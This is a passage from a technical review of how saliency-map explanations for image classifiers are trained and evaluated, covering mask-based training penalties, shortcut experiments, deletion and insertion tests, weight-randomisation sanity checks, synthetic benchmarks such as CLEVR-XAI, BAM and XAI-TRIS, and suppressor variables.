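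A classifier can satisfy the map term in the loss while using the same evidence as before. Grad-CAM shows where the last layer's detectors respond, but each position in that layer draws on a wide area of the photograph. The network could detect the snowboard in an early layer and pass this information to the positions over the man's face. The Grad-CAM map would then highlight his face, even though removing the snowboard would still change the answer.

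Plain gradients have a similar loophole. Suppose a classifier's score for "nodule" depends on the brightness of a watermark, which is 0 when absent and 1 when present. If the score jumps at a brightness of 0.5 and is flat on either side, the gradient is zero for every training image. A penalty on gradients outside the nodule would also be zero, but adding the watermark could still change the prediction from "no nodule" to "nodule".

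These examples describe possibilities, and an experiment is needed to establish whether they occur. The X-ray study by Faruqui and Dubey has the same limitation as the gender study. They trained four networks to recognise 14 kinds of abnormality in 15,000 chest X-rays. The penalty raised the share of Grad-CAM saliency inside the boxes from 14.0% to 62.5% for a convolutional network, and from 5–10% to 40–57% for three transformers. Average precision, a measure of classification performance, rose by 3 to 7 points for three of the networks and fell slightly for the fourth. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so some of these smaller changes may be due to chance. They note that Grad-CAM was both the training signal and the main measure, so better localisation is not direct evidence of faithfulness.

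### Allowing for imperfect masks

If the masks contain errors, the map term trains the classifier to match those errors. *RES*, by Gao and colleagues, changes the loss in three ways to allow for imprecise edges, missing regions and the difference between a binary mask and a continuous map.

The method uses the grids F and C, which record the pixels that annotators accepted and rejected. It converts the saliency map to a grid M̂, with 1 where the saliency is above a threshold and −1 elsewhere, and chooses the threshold that gives the best agreement with the annotators. The loss for the map is

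max(0, ‖M̂ − (F − C)‖ − α) + d(M, h(F, C)),

calculated only over pixels that annotators marked. M is the original graded map. The slack α is an amount of disagreement that costs nothing. If it corresponds to 10 pixels, a map that disagrees with the annotator on 12 pixels incurs a penalty for only 2. The function h blurs the edges of the marked regions, so a map can fade out gradually near a boundary. The training procedure learns how much to blur, because annotators differ in how accurately they draw.

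The negative marks in C are essential because the formula skips unmarked pixels. If an annotator marks a man's face and leaves everything else blank, the formula doesn't penalize highlighting his snowboard. A map that highlighted the whole photograph would fit the first term perfectly, because the threshold could drop low enough to include every pixel.

In experiments with gender and scene photographs, Gao and colleagues found that *RES* improved both predictions and explanations. Sun and colleagues chose it for DeepFuse because it had outperformed the method from *Aligning Eyes* and coped better with annotation errors. Its more tolerant comparison between map and mask makes the training target more accurate, but the target is still a map, so the loopholes in Grad-CAM and gradients remain.

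### Random masks and new shapes

Researchers can test whether human masks matter by replacing them with random ones. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a study of models that answer questions about images, cites earlier work in which such models improved even with random masks. This suggests that the extra training term helped for some reason unrelated to the marked regions.

Their own method, VisFIS, combines the two approaches by penalising saliency in the wrong place and training the model on images with the important or unimportant parts removed. They tested it on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, with test questions whose wording was a less reliable guide to the answer than in training. Accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with correct masks and fell to 33.3% with random ones, so the content of the masks mattered.

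The most accurate version improved even though its maps agreed less with the human masks, with rank correlation falling from 0.29 to 0.23. Ying and colleagues also examined four million individual predictions and found that agreement with the mask went with correct answers only when the map was also faithful. For the most faithful maps, the model was right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. For unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy.

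In this experiment, the term that penalises mismatch between the map and the mask raised accuracy by 4.8 points when used alone, slightly more than training on the important parts alone. But the shortcut was in the wording of the question, so anything that made the model use the image more could help. A classifier that relies on a watermark already uses the image and needs to use a different part of it.

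Another check is to test classifiers on new images that follow the same rule. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, then tested them on pentagons made by keeping only a vertical slice from the middle of each triangle. The pentagons include the tip and part of the base, which together show the direction, but not the outer corners. With 50 training images, classifiers trained only on labels were right 71.3% of the time on the pentagons. Adding a penalty on gradients outside the marked region lowered this to 59.6%.

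Tao and Shokri suggest that the two parts of the loss can conflict, leaving the classifier worse at both. Their method instead alternates between them, training on labels in one step and adjusting an extra layer in the next so that the network's internal representation of the full image resembles its representation of the marked region alone. This raised accuracy on the pentagons to 83.3%. But in a similar test with 1,000 training images of foxes and cats, 90% of them from one category, the method did no better than ordinary training.

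### An experiment with known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, made the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They pasted pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, onto photographs from CIFAR-10, giving each item a random size, angle and position. The classifier had to name the item of clothing. Because the researchers made the images themselves, they had an exact mask for every object, so annotation errors cannot explain the results.

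They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. With ten categories, a shortcut chosen at random would match the clothing 10% of the time. In the training sets, the shortcut matched 50%, 80% or 95% of the time.

For each setting, Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested four objectives from VisFIS, separately and together.

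| Objective | What it adds to the prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The prediction loss for an image that shows only the object |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for favouring any category when a blank circle covers the object |
| Invariance | The share of saliency outside the object |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the mask |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the images, while invariance and alignment constrain the saliency map. Alignment rewards even highlighting across the whole object, because the cosine similarity between the map and the mask is 1 when the two are proportional. Invariance still allows the classifier to concentrate on one part of the object, such as a sleeve.

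The main test used 5,000 images in which the shortcut was random. Ordinary ResNet18 classifiers did worse on this test the more reliable the shortcut had been in training, most clearly for the square and the tint, so they had learned to use it. The two objectives that constrain the saliency map raised the share of saliency inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on foreground-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less.

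All these accuracy gains may be slightly overstated. According to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ and chose the one with the best accuracy on this same test, although an appendix mentions a separate validation set. Picking the best of five results could make even a useless objective appear to improve accuracy a little, which matters most for the 1.6-point gain.

Behavioural checks agreed with the accuracy results. The sufficiency objective most reliably shifted the ResNet18's reliance from the shortcut towards the object, as measured by comparing accuracy on the object alone with accuracy on the shortcut alone, a version of the foreground-minus-context difference. The uncertainty objective sometimes reduced reliance on the shortcut, but it often also made the classifier worse at recognising the object. When all four objectives were combined, their benefits did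 not add up, and accuracy often fell considerably on images where the shortcut still worked. Some loss on those images is expected, because a classifier that stops using the shortcut loses a cue that helps there.

How much the maps improved depended on the explanation method. The training used plain gradients, and the gains were clearest for plain gradients and two related methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They were weaker and less consistent for three methods that hide parts of the image and record the effect. If the classifiers had simply switched to using the object, the maps from those three methods should have clearly improved too.

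### Why colour shortcuts resisted

The coloured square and the background lie outside the object, so blanking out everything except the object removes them. A tint also covers the object, so a shirt in a foreground-only image is still tinted, and a classifier can still predict the category from its colour.

Penalties on the saliency map have the same problem. A classifier that reads the tint from the shirt's pixels can have all its saliency inside the mask, which is a perfect result for invariance. The mask shows where the evidence is but not which property of those pixels the classifier should use. For the tint, the two map penalties were more competitive with sufficiency, though their gains were small and inconsistent. Randomly recolouring the training images would address the tint directly, without a mask.

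The same limit applies to the tissue images in Camelyon17. Training a classifier to match outlines of the tumours would not stop it from identifying an image's hospital by the colour of the tissue inside those outlines.

### Why faithfulness sometimes fell

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by blanking out pixels in order of saliency. A map scores well if blanking out the most salient pixels first changes the classifier's prediction quickly and blanking out the least salient first changes it slowly.

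A classifier that relies on the coloured square can easily score high on this test, because its map highlights the square and removing the square changes the answer. Training with masks may shift the highlighting to the shirt while the classifier still partly depends on the square. Removing the shirt's pixels then changes the answer less than you would expect from the map, so the score falls.

This seems to have happened with the ResNet18 when the square matched the label 95% of the time. With all four objectives combined, accuracy improved on images with random squares, the classifier relied more on the clothing, and the maps highlighted the clothing more. But faithfulness fell for several explanation methods. The researchers think training changed the explanations more than it changed the classifier.

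That interpretation doesn't fully account for sufficiency, which never trains the map. With a background that matched 95% of the time, sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the object but lowered faithfulness for all six explanation methods. One possible reason is that the classifier had been trained on images with blank areas, so blanking out pixels disturbed it less. But the researchers got broadly similar results when they added noise to the pixels instead, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

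The experiment used small artificial images and only one explanation method during training, so the effects may be larger or smaller for medical scans. Dembinsky and colleagues don't reject map penalties altogether, and cite a study of cracks in materials where the penalty was useful. The target map in that study came from the physics of the stress around the crack.

### Alignment scores after training on masks

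Once a classifier has been trained on masks, its alignment score is no longer an independent test of which features it uses. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it.

The invented lung scans show how large the error could be. Suppose an explanation method is right 90% of the time in a dry run, and a classifier that relies on a watermark in 80 of 100 scans scores 18%. Training with masks then moves the highlighting to the nodule in 54 of those 80 scans, which raises the score to 72%, but the classifier still uses the watermark in all 80. The earlier formula would put its reliance on the watermark at 1 − 0.72/0.9, or 20%, when it is still 80%. The formula fails because the dry run measured the method's accuracy on classifiers that nobody had trained to produce particular maps.

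Testing on new images doesn't fix this, because a classifier that has learned to produce maps that highlight nodules may do so just as well on scans it has never seen. Using a different explanation method helps somewhat, particularly one that alters the image, but removing the watermark or making it random is a stronger check.

Training a classifier to match the masks also biases comparisons between explanation methods. If the training used Grad-CAM maps, Grad-CAM gains an advantage over RISE that is unrelated to its accuracy. Researchers who want to rank methods should therefore use classifiers that were not trained on maps from any of the methods being compared. This matters for Saliency-Bench because much of its gender data came from research on explanation-guided training. Anyone who reports an alignment score on it should state whether the classifier was trained with masks and, if so,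 which explanation method the training used.

### Rewarding a vision-language model

The same issue arises with models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about an image. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL on 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The model wrote eight responses to each question. Training rewarded each response for a correct answer, the right format and the share of its saliency inside the box, and made the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

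Their saliency map estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the answer through the written reasoning. It counts only direct contributions, so it is fast enough to calculate during training. The table shows the results for the larger model on separate test questions from the same dataset.

| Version | Saliency inside the box | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
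| Trained without the saliency reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with the saliency reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement also occurred without the saliency reward. The rest shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for, since the test used the same type of map and box as the reward.

The saliency reward does seem to have improved the answers. It raised average accuracy across nine other benchmarks by 1.5 points. Over half of that gain came from one benchmark, where the model has to find the odd one out in an image, and the gain on the other eight averaged 0.8 points. A version trained without the reward for correct answers, using only the saliency reward, scored just 0.6 points lower than the full version. This is reasonable evidence that the model learned something useful from the boxes, though it doesn't establish that the maps correctly show what the model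 used.

Gong and colleagues treat overlap with the boxes as a measure of faithfulness, but they also ran separate checks. In deletion and insertion tests, their maps did about as well as those from existing methods, or better. They ran these tests on the smaller model before training, so the results don't show whether the maps stayed faithful after the model was trained to produce particular ones. Twelve volunteers also rated ten examples, and the average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. The volunteers judged whether the maps looked coherent and relevant, which an inaccurate map can also do.

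The most relevant check added noise to different parts of the image. Gong and colleagues report that noise inside the box hurt the trained model more than the original, which would suggest that the trained model relied more on the marked region. They also report that noise in the background hurt it less, but this doesn't match their table. The trained model started from a higher accuracy (74.4% compared with 70.8%) and lost at least as many points as the original in all four noise conditions. They also left the version trained without the saliency reward out of this check, so any change in reliance could have come from the rest of the training.

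## Tests that do not depend on human masks

The noise check by Gong and colleagues shows that researchers can test an explanation without first deciding where the evidence should be. Most tests of this kind alter the image, scramble the classifier or use artificial images whose labels follow a known rule.

### Insertion and deletion

A deletion test removes pixels from an image, most salient first, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order. If P(r) is the confidence after a fraction r of the pixels has gone or come back, the score is the area under the curve:

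score = ∫₀¹ P(r) dr.

A good map has a low deletion score, because confidence falls quickly, and a high insertion score, because it recovers quickly.

Suppose a classifier relies on the watermark in a lung scan and gives "nodule" a probability of 0.9. One saliency map ranks the watermark's pixels first, while another ranks the nodule's pixels first and the watermark's near the end. The table gives invented confidences for both maps.

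| Pixels removed or added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, watermark map | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Deletion, nodule map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.600 |
| Insertion, watermark map | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Insertion, nodule map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.400 |

The areas are calculated with straight lines between the points, so the first is 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1/2). The watermark map scores better on both tests, although it would count as a miss in the pointing game. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two scores by subtracting deletion from insertion, which here gives 0.55 for the watermark map and −0.20 for the nodule map.

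The two tests can also disagree. Suppose either the nodule or the watermark alone is enough to give the classifier a confidence of 0.9. If a map highlights the whole watermark, keeping only the highlighted pixels leaves the confidence at 0.9, but so does removing them, because the nodule is still there. Another map might highlight half of each cue. Removing those pixels damages both cues and might lower the confidence to 0.4, while keeping only those pixels might give 0.5. The first map therefore does better than the second when the test keeps the highlighted pixels, but worse when it removes them.

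Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. Two of them correspond to keeping and removing the highlighted features. The third, infidelity, also takes account of the size of the saliency values. It changes the input x by a random amount I and compares the change that the map φ predicts with the actual change in the classifier's score s:

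infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. In the lung example, keeping only the watermark shows whether it could cause a diagnosis by itself, while removing it shows whether the diagnosis depends on it.

### How altered images distort the scores

Deletion tests have the same problem as the masked X-rays. Yang and Kim (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that performance may drop because the image was altered, not because important pixels were lost.

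Researchers can instead remove the most salient pixels from both the training and test images, train a new classifier, and check whether accuracy falls more than when they remove random pixels. But this test also provides little information about the original classifier.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the choice of replacement for removed patches can matter. The researchers trained a vision transformer on breast MRI scans labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing patches in steps of 5%. They replaced the patches with black, white or the lowest brightness in the scan, or used attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculations. The table gives the deletion scores for a random order and three explanation methods. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention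 weights with gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method did clearly better than a random order. All the scores were close to one third. A classifier that gave the same output for every altered scan would have an average confidence of one third, because its three probabilities add up to 1. A few black patches were probably enough to determine the output, whatever the rest of the scan showed. The patches were also far darker than anything in the scans.

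The researchers conclude that methods perform about as well as random masking when the replacement has a fixed brightness. Their results support this for black but not for white, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout clearly beat random masking. They also stress that the replacement changes which of these two methods ranks higher, but the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The stronger finding is that a poor replacement can hide real differences between methods. Attention masking avoids the problem, but it works only for transformers.

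The choice of class also matters. Grad-CAM explains a particular diagnosis, while plain attention rollout gives the same map for all three diagnoses. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had a better (lower) deletion score than rollout, 0.336 against 0.413. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its score worsened to 0.475, which was not clearly better than random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from using the diagnosis being explained. A fair comparison should give every method the same information, or at least report class-specific methods separately from those that give one map for all classes.

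Patch size and the number of steps may also affect the ranking. The MRI researchers list both among the known sensitivities of deletion tests but did not vary either. They did compare the full curve with its first 30%, where Gradient Attention Rollout moved slightly ahead of Grad-CAM, again by less than the uncertainty.

The choice of replacement doesn't always make such a difference. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on everyday photographs and found similar trends with black pixels, blurring and noise. Black is an ordinary colour in a photograph, which may be why it caused less trouble there than in the MRI scans.

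The colour that replaces deleted pixels can also favour a particular method. Integrated Gradients usually compares the image with a black one, so it gives no importance to pixels that are already black. A deletion test that replaces pixels with black leaves those pixels unchanged, so it cannot detect when the method wrongly ignores them. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) avoids this by replacing pixels with the average colour of the dataset.

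Even a well-designed test covers only one sequence of altered images. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce a confident answer along that sequence, but not that the classifier processes them as it does the full image. The paper also optimises the insertion score directly, and a method designed to score well on this test needs checking with another one.

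### Scrambling the classifier

An explanation of a classifier should change if the classifier does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned.

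They also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could not have learned any real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps did not change no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

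The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the map is displayed. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. But the signs of the values had changed. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Software that displays only the size of each value would hide this change.

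*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check also depends on the images. It introduced tasks in which each image contained more than one object but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because it highlighted the correct object and its maps differed from those of a random network. If a photograph has only one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, which could make a reasonable method look insensitive.

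Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate. A program that used the network's weights to generate a pattern of random dots would pass, because new weights would produce new dots. Randomisation checks are therefore most useful for rejecting methods. They need little computation and no annotations, and the blob finder from the earlier example would fail them.

### Images in which the evidence is known

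Researchers can avoid altering the image during the test if they design the dataset so that they know what determines each label, as in the experiments with planted watermarks. Other datasets use whole scenes, pasted objects or simple shapes, and they differ in how thoroughly anyone has checked that the classifier uses the intended evidence.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A network answers questions about each scene, such as what colour a particular object is. The program that generates the scene records where every object is, so it can produce an exact mask of the objects a question is about. The dataset has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions that each concern one object and 100,000 complex questions that may involve several.

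With ordinary photographs, a method can score well by highlighting the only prominent object. Asking questions about a scene solves this problem because two questions about the same scene can have different masks, so a map that ignores the question will get at least one of them wrong. Arras and colleagues compared ten explanation methods this way, and some of their findings contradicted earlier comparisons.

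The background is the same grey surface in every scene, so it carries no information about the answer. This is a good reason to expect the network to use the objects, but it is based on the design of the images, not on a measurement of the network. The network could still answer from part of an object, or use a neighbouring object to help find the right one. Arras and colleagues allow for the first possibility by using scores that don't require a map to fill the whole object.

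Yang and Kim tested their classifiers more directly. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images made by pasting ten kinds of object onto ten kinds of scene, with every combination equally common. They trained one classifier to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes, then removed the object and the scene in turn. With ten classes for each task, guessing would be right 10% of the time.

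| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object only | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |

A good explanation method should give the object more saliency for the object classifier than for the scene classifier, because only the object classifier needs the object to make its predictions. Yang and Kim score a method by the difference in the object's average saliency between the two classifiers. Since both classifiers receive the same images, a method that highlights the object just because it stands out gets no credit.

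This score tests only whether a method can detect a large difference in importance. Yang and Kim also tried to create a finer scale by pasting dogs into all the images of between one and ten scene categories. A dog becomes a less useful clue as it appears in more kinds of scene, and is useless once it appears in all ten. When they removed the dogs, accuracy on bamboo forests fell by 14 to 21 points if the dogs had appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and by at most 2 points if they had appeared in seven or more. The classifiers' reliance on dogs therefore seems to have changed in one large step, so a method shouldn't score lower because its maps don't change gradually.

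FunnyBirds takes a similar approach with artificial birds. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a synthetic dataset for testing explanation methods by changing the images. Because a program draws the birds, researchers can leave out a part without leaving a black patch, then compare the effect on the classifier with the saliency of that part. This measures what the classifier uses, provided that it works on incomplete birds.

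*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses even simpler images, 64 pixels wide, with T-shaped and L-shaped figures on a noisy background. In the easiest task, a T in one corner means one label and an L in the opposite corner means the other. The mask covers both corners in every image, because the empty corner is just as informative as the figure.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on three types of network and found that none was best overall. In two of the harder tasks, when the background noise was smooth, an edge detector outperformed nearly all the methods. The networks were also checked less thoroughly than those in BAM. Clark and colleagues required only about 80% accuracy, which shows that a network learned something useful but not which pixels it used. They acknowledge that a network might use only part of a figure, and one of their scores measures only the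 share of saliency inside the mask, so it does not penalise an explanation for highlighting only that part.

All these images are simpler than real scans. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) combines the XAI-TRIS images with brain scans that contain artificial lesions and have more natural shapes and backgrounds.

### Suppressor variables

Even when researchers know exactly how a dataset works, they may disagree about what an explanation should highlight. One source of disagreement is the suppressor variable, a feature that has no relationship with the label by itself but helps a classifier interpret another feature. For example, the brightness of a photograph's background may be unrelated to whether the object is a cup or a bowl, but a classifier could use it to correct for the lighting.

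Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example. The label z is either 1 or −1, and η is random noise. The classifier receives two features:

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

The second feature is pure noise, so it doesn't predict the label on its own. But subtracting it from the first gives x₁ − x₂ = z, which always gives the right label. For example, if z is 1 and the noise is −1.5, x₁ is −0.5 and suggests the wrong label. Subtracting x₂ gives −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.

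A map of this classifier could reasonably highlight x₂, because the classifier uses it. The plain gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two features look equally important. x₂ also matters in a deletion test. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, removing x₂ raises the average squared error from 0 to 0.5, and removing x₁ raises it to 1.5.

Wilming and colleagues consider highlighting x₂ a mistake. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the label. Otherwise, a doctor who sees a highlighted patch of background might conclude that it is related to the disease. They also object to judging explanations with deletion tests, because these tests are themselves explanation methods and share the same weakness.

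This rule makes sense for someone who wants to learn about the disease, but it is wrong for someone checking the classifier. If a scanner fault changed x₂, the classifier would start making mistakes, and an engineer would want a map that showed why. Leaving out x₂ is an error under the field's usual definition of faithfulness.

The proposed rule also has trouble with one of the tasks in XAI-TRIS. Each image contains a T and an L, each lighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether the two match. Half of the images with each label have a light T, so the T's shade alone doesn't help predict the label, and neither does the L's. Applied to one pixel at a time, the rule would exclude both figures, even though together they determine the label. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features that are related to the label "by construction", but they don't extend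 this to suppressors.

Unlike a suppressor, a watermark that appears mainly on scans with nodules predicts the label. It therefore meets Wilming and colleagues' condition for importance, although it has nothing to do with the disease. "Relevant" can mean that the classifier uses a feature, that the feature predicts the label, or that an expert would accept it as evidence. The watermark is relevant in the first two senses, and the suppressor only in the first.

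### Running both kinds of test together

The 2025 version of Saliency-Bench reports an insertion score alongside IoU and the pointing game. On the gender images, Integrated Gradients had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM (0.344 against 0.130) but a much lower insertion score (0.363 against 0.688). The IoU scores may be unreliable, since they seem to come from the 2023 version. If they are roughly right, Integrated Gradients matched the human masks better than Grad-CAM did but was less faithful to the model by this test.

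Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlations between the scores for each explanation method. With the ResNet-18 classifier, the correlation between IoU and insertion ranged from 0.26 for occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, to 0.72 for a method that multiplies the gradients by the image. All the correlations were positive. For Integrated Gradients, their text gives the correlation between IoU and insertion as 0.7024, but their table lists it as 0.363 and gives 0.7024 as the correlation between the pointing game and insertion.

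These correlations don't show that a better-aligned method is more faithful. Each was calculated for a single method, so it probably compares images rather than methods. A positive correlation would then mean that images with well-aligned maps also tend to have high insertion scores, perhaps because they contain large, clear objects. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the published IoU and insertion scores is −0.37 for the gender images and 0.26 for the nodules. Six methods are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, but there is no sign of a strong relationship.

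The correlations also changed between versions. For Grad-CAM, the correlation between IoU and the pointing game fell from 0.9 in 2023 to 0.37 in 2025, while for Integrated Gradients it rose from −0.1 to 0.85. The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which method allows one score to substitute for the other.

Either RISE or occlusion had the highest insertion score on seven of the eight datasets with ResNet-18. They may be more faithful, but they also hide parts of the image much as the test does, which gives them an advantage. A randomisation check or a dataset like BAM would help separate these two possible reasons for their high scores.

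In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. They used a convolutional network, a vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. SmoothGrad ranked first overall for the convolutional network but eleventh for the transformer, and occlusion ranked first for CLIP. With the convolutional network, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT scans.

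The study groups its scores into faithfulness, localisation and robustness, but the localisation scores don't use human masks. They measure whether the classifier's answer recovers when the most salient parts of a blurred image are restored, so they are closer to an insertion test than to IoU. Despite this similarity, occlusion had a low insertion score on the convolutional network (0.248) but a high score when the test started from a blurred image (0.624).

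Kowsar and colleagues average the ranks from all six scores, which makes the overall ranking hard to interpret. One score measures how little the map changes when someone adds a little noise to the image. A map that always highlighted the centre would never change, so it would get the best possible rank on that score without explaining anything. Reading each score separately is safer.

### Judging a map by the question its user asks

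Elisha and colleagues argue that some of this disagreement arises because saliency maps answer different questions. Someone might want to know why a classifier labelled a photograph "sports car", why it chose "sports car" over "convertible", or why it detected a car at all. A map that highlights the wheels could be a good explanation of why it detected a car but a poor explanation of why it chose "sports car" over "convertible".

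They classify questions in two ways. A question can concern one category by itself or compare it with an alternative, and it can concern a narrow class such as huskies or a broad group such as dogs. They then propose four variants of the deletion test for comparisons and groups. In the simplest, the map shows what favours category B over category A, where A is the classifier's first choice and B its second. The test removes the highlighted pixels and measures

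f_A − f_B,

the difference between the two probabilities, averaged over the steps from 10% to 90% of pixels removed. If the map found what supported B, then A should stay well ahead.

Asking why a classifier chose one category over another is useful for some datasets in Saliency-Bench but not for others. With only two categories, asking why the classifier chose "woman" is the same as asking why it chose "woman" over "man", because the two probabilities add up to 1. The pet dataset has many breeds, so the two questions can have different answers.

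Elisha and colleagues adapted ten explanation methods to their questions and tested them on four classifiers. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which combines information from several layers of the network, scored highest on all four new measures. Three of the researchers had helped to develop it. It also did best on the standard deletion test, so its success doesn't depend only on the new measures. But it came third on an existing score for comparisons, and the researchers treat this as evidence that the score is flawed, which assumes that IIA should have won.

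Their results also suggest that the question has little effect on which method is best and matters more for choosing which map to show. For the convolutional networks, IIA came first on all four measures, followed by Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, with SHAP and Integrated Gradients last.

The published numbers don't support their conclusion that broad groups are easier to explain than single classes, which they base on the groups' higher scores. The score for a single group averages the fall in probability over its members. Since each group has at least five members and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the average can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. But the table lists scores of up to 46.57, apparently as percentages. The software may have added up the probabilities instead of averaging them. In any case, the four formulas have different ranges, so a higher score on one doesn't mean the question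 was easier.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what someone wants to claim about a saliency map or the method that produced it.

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The classifier's confidence depends on the highlighted pixels | Whether the altered images caused some of the fall |
| Insertion | The highlighted pixels are enough for a confident answer | Whether other pixels would also be enough |
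| Random weights | The map depends on what the classifier learned | Whether it highlights the right features |
| Shuffled labels | The map depends on how images and labels were related in training | Whether it highlights the right features |
| Questions about artificial scenes (CLEVR-XAI) | The method can find the object that a question is about | Whether the network used the whole object, or others nearby |
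| Two classifiers that need different parts of the image (BAM) | The method gives an object more saliency when the classifier needs it | Whether it can detect small differences in reliance |
| Artificial objects that researchers can change (FunnyBirds) | The map agrees with the measured effect of changing each part | Whether the method works as well on real photographs |
| Shapes on a noisy background (XAI-TRIS) | The map highlights pixels that determine the label | Whether the classifier also used a suppressor |
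| Deletion that compares two categories | The highlighted pixels favour one category over the other | Whether the altered images affected the two categories differently |
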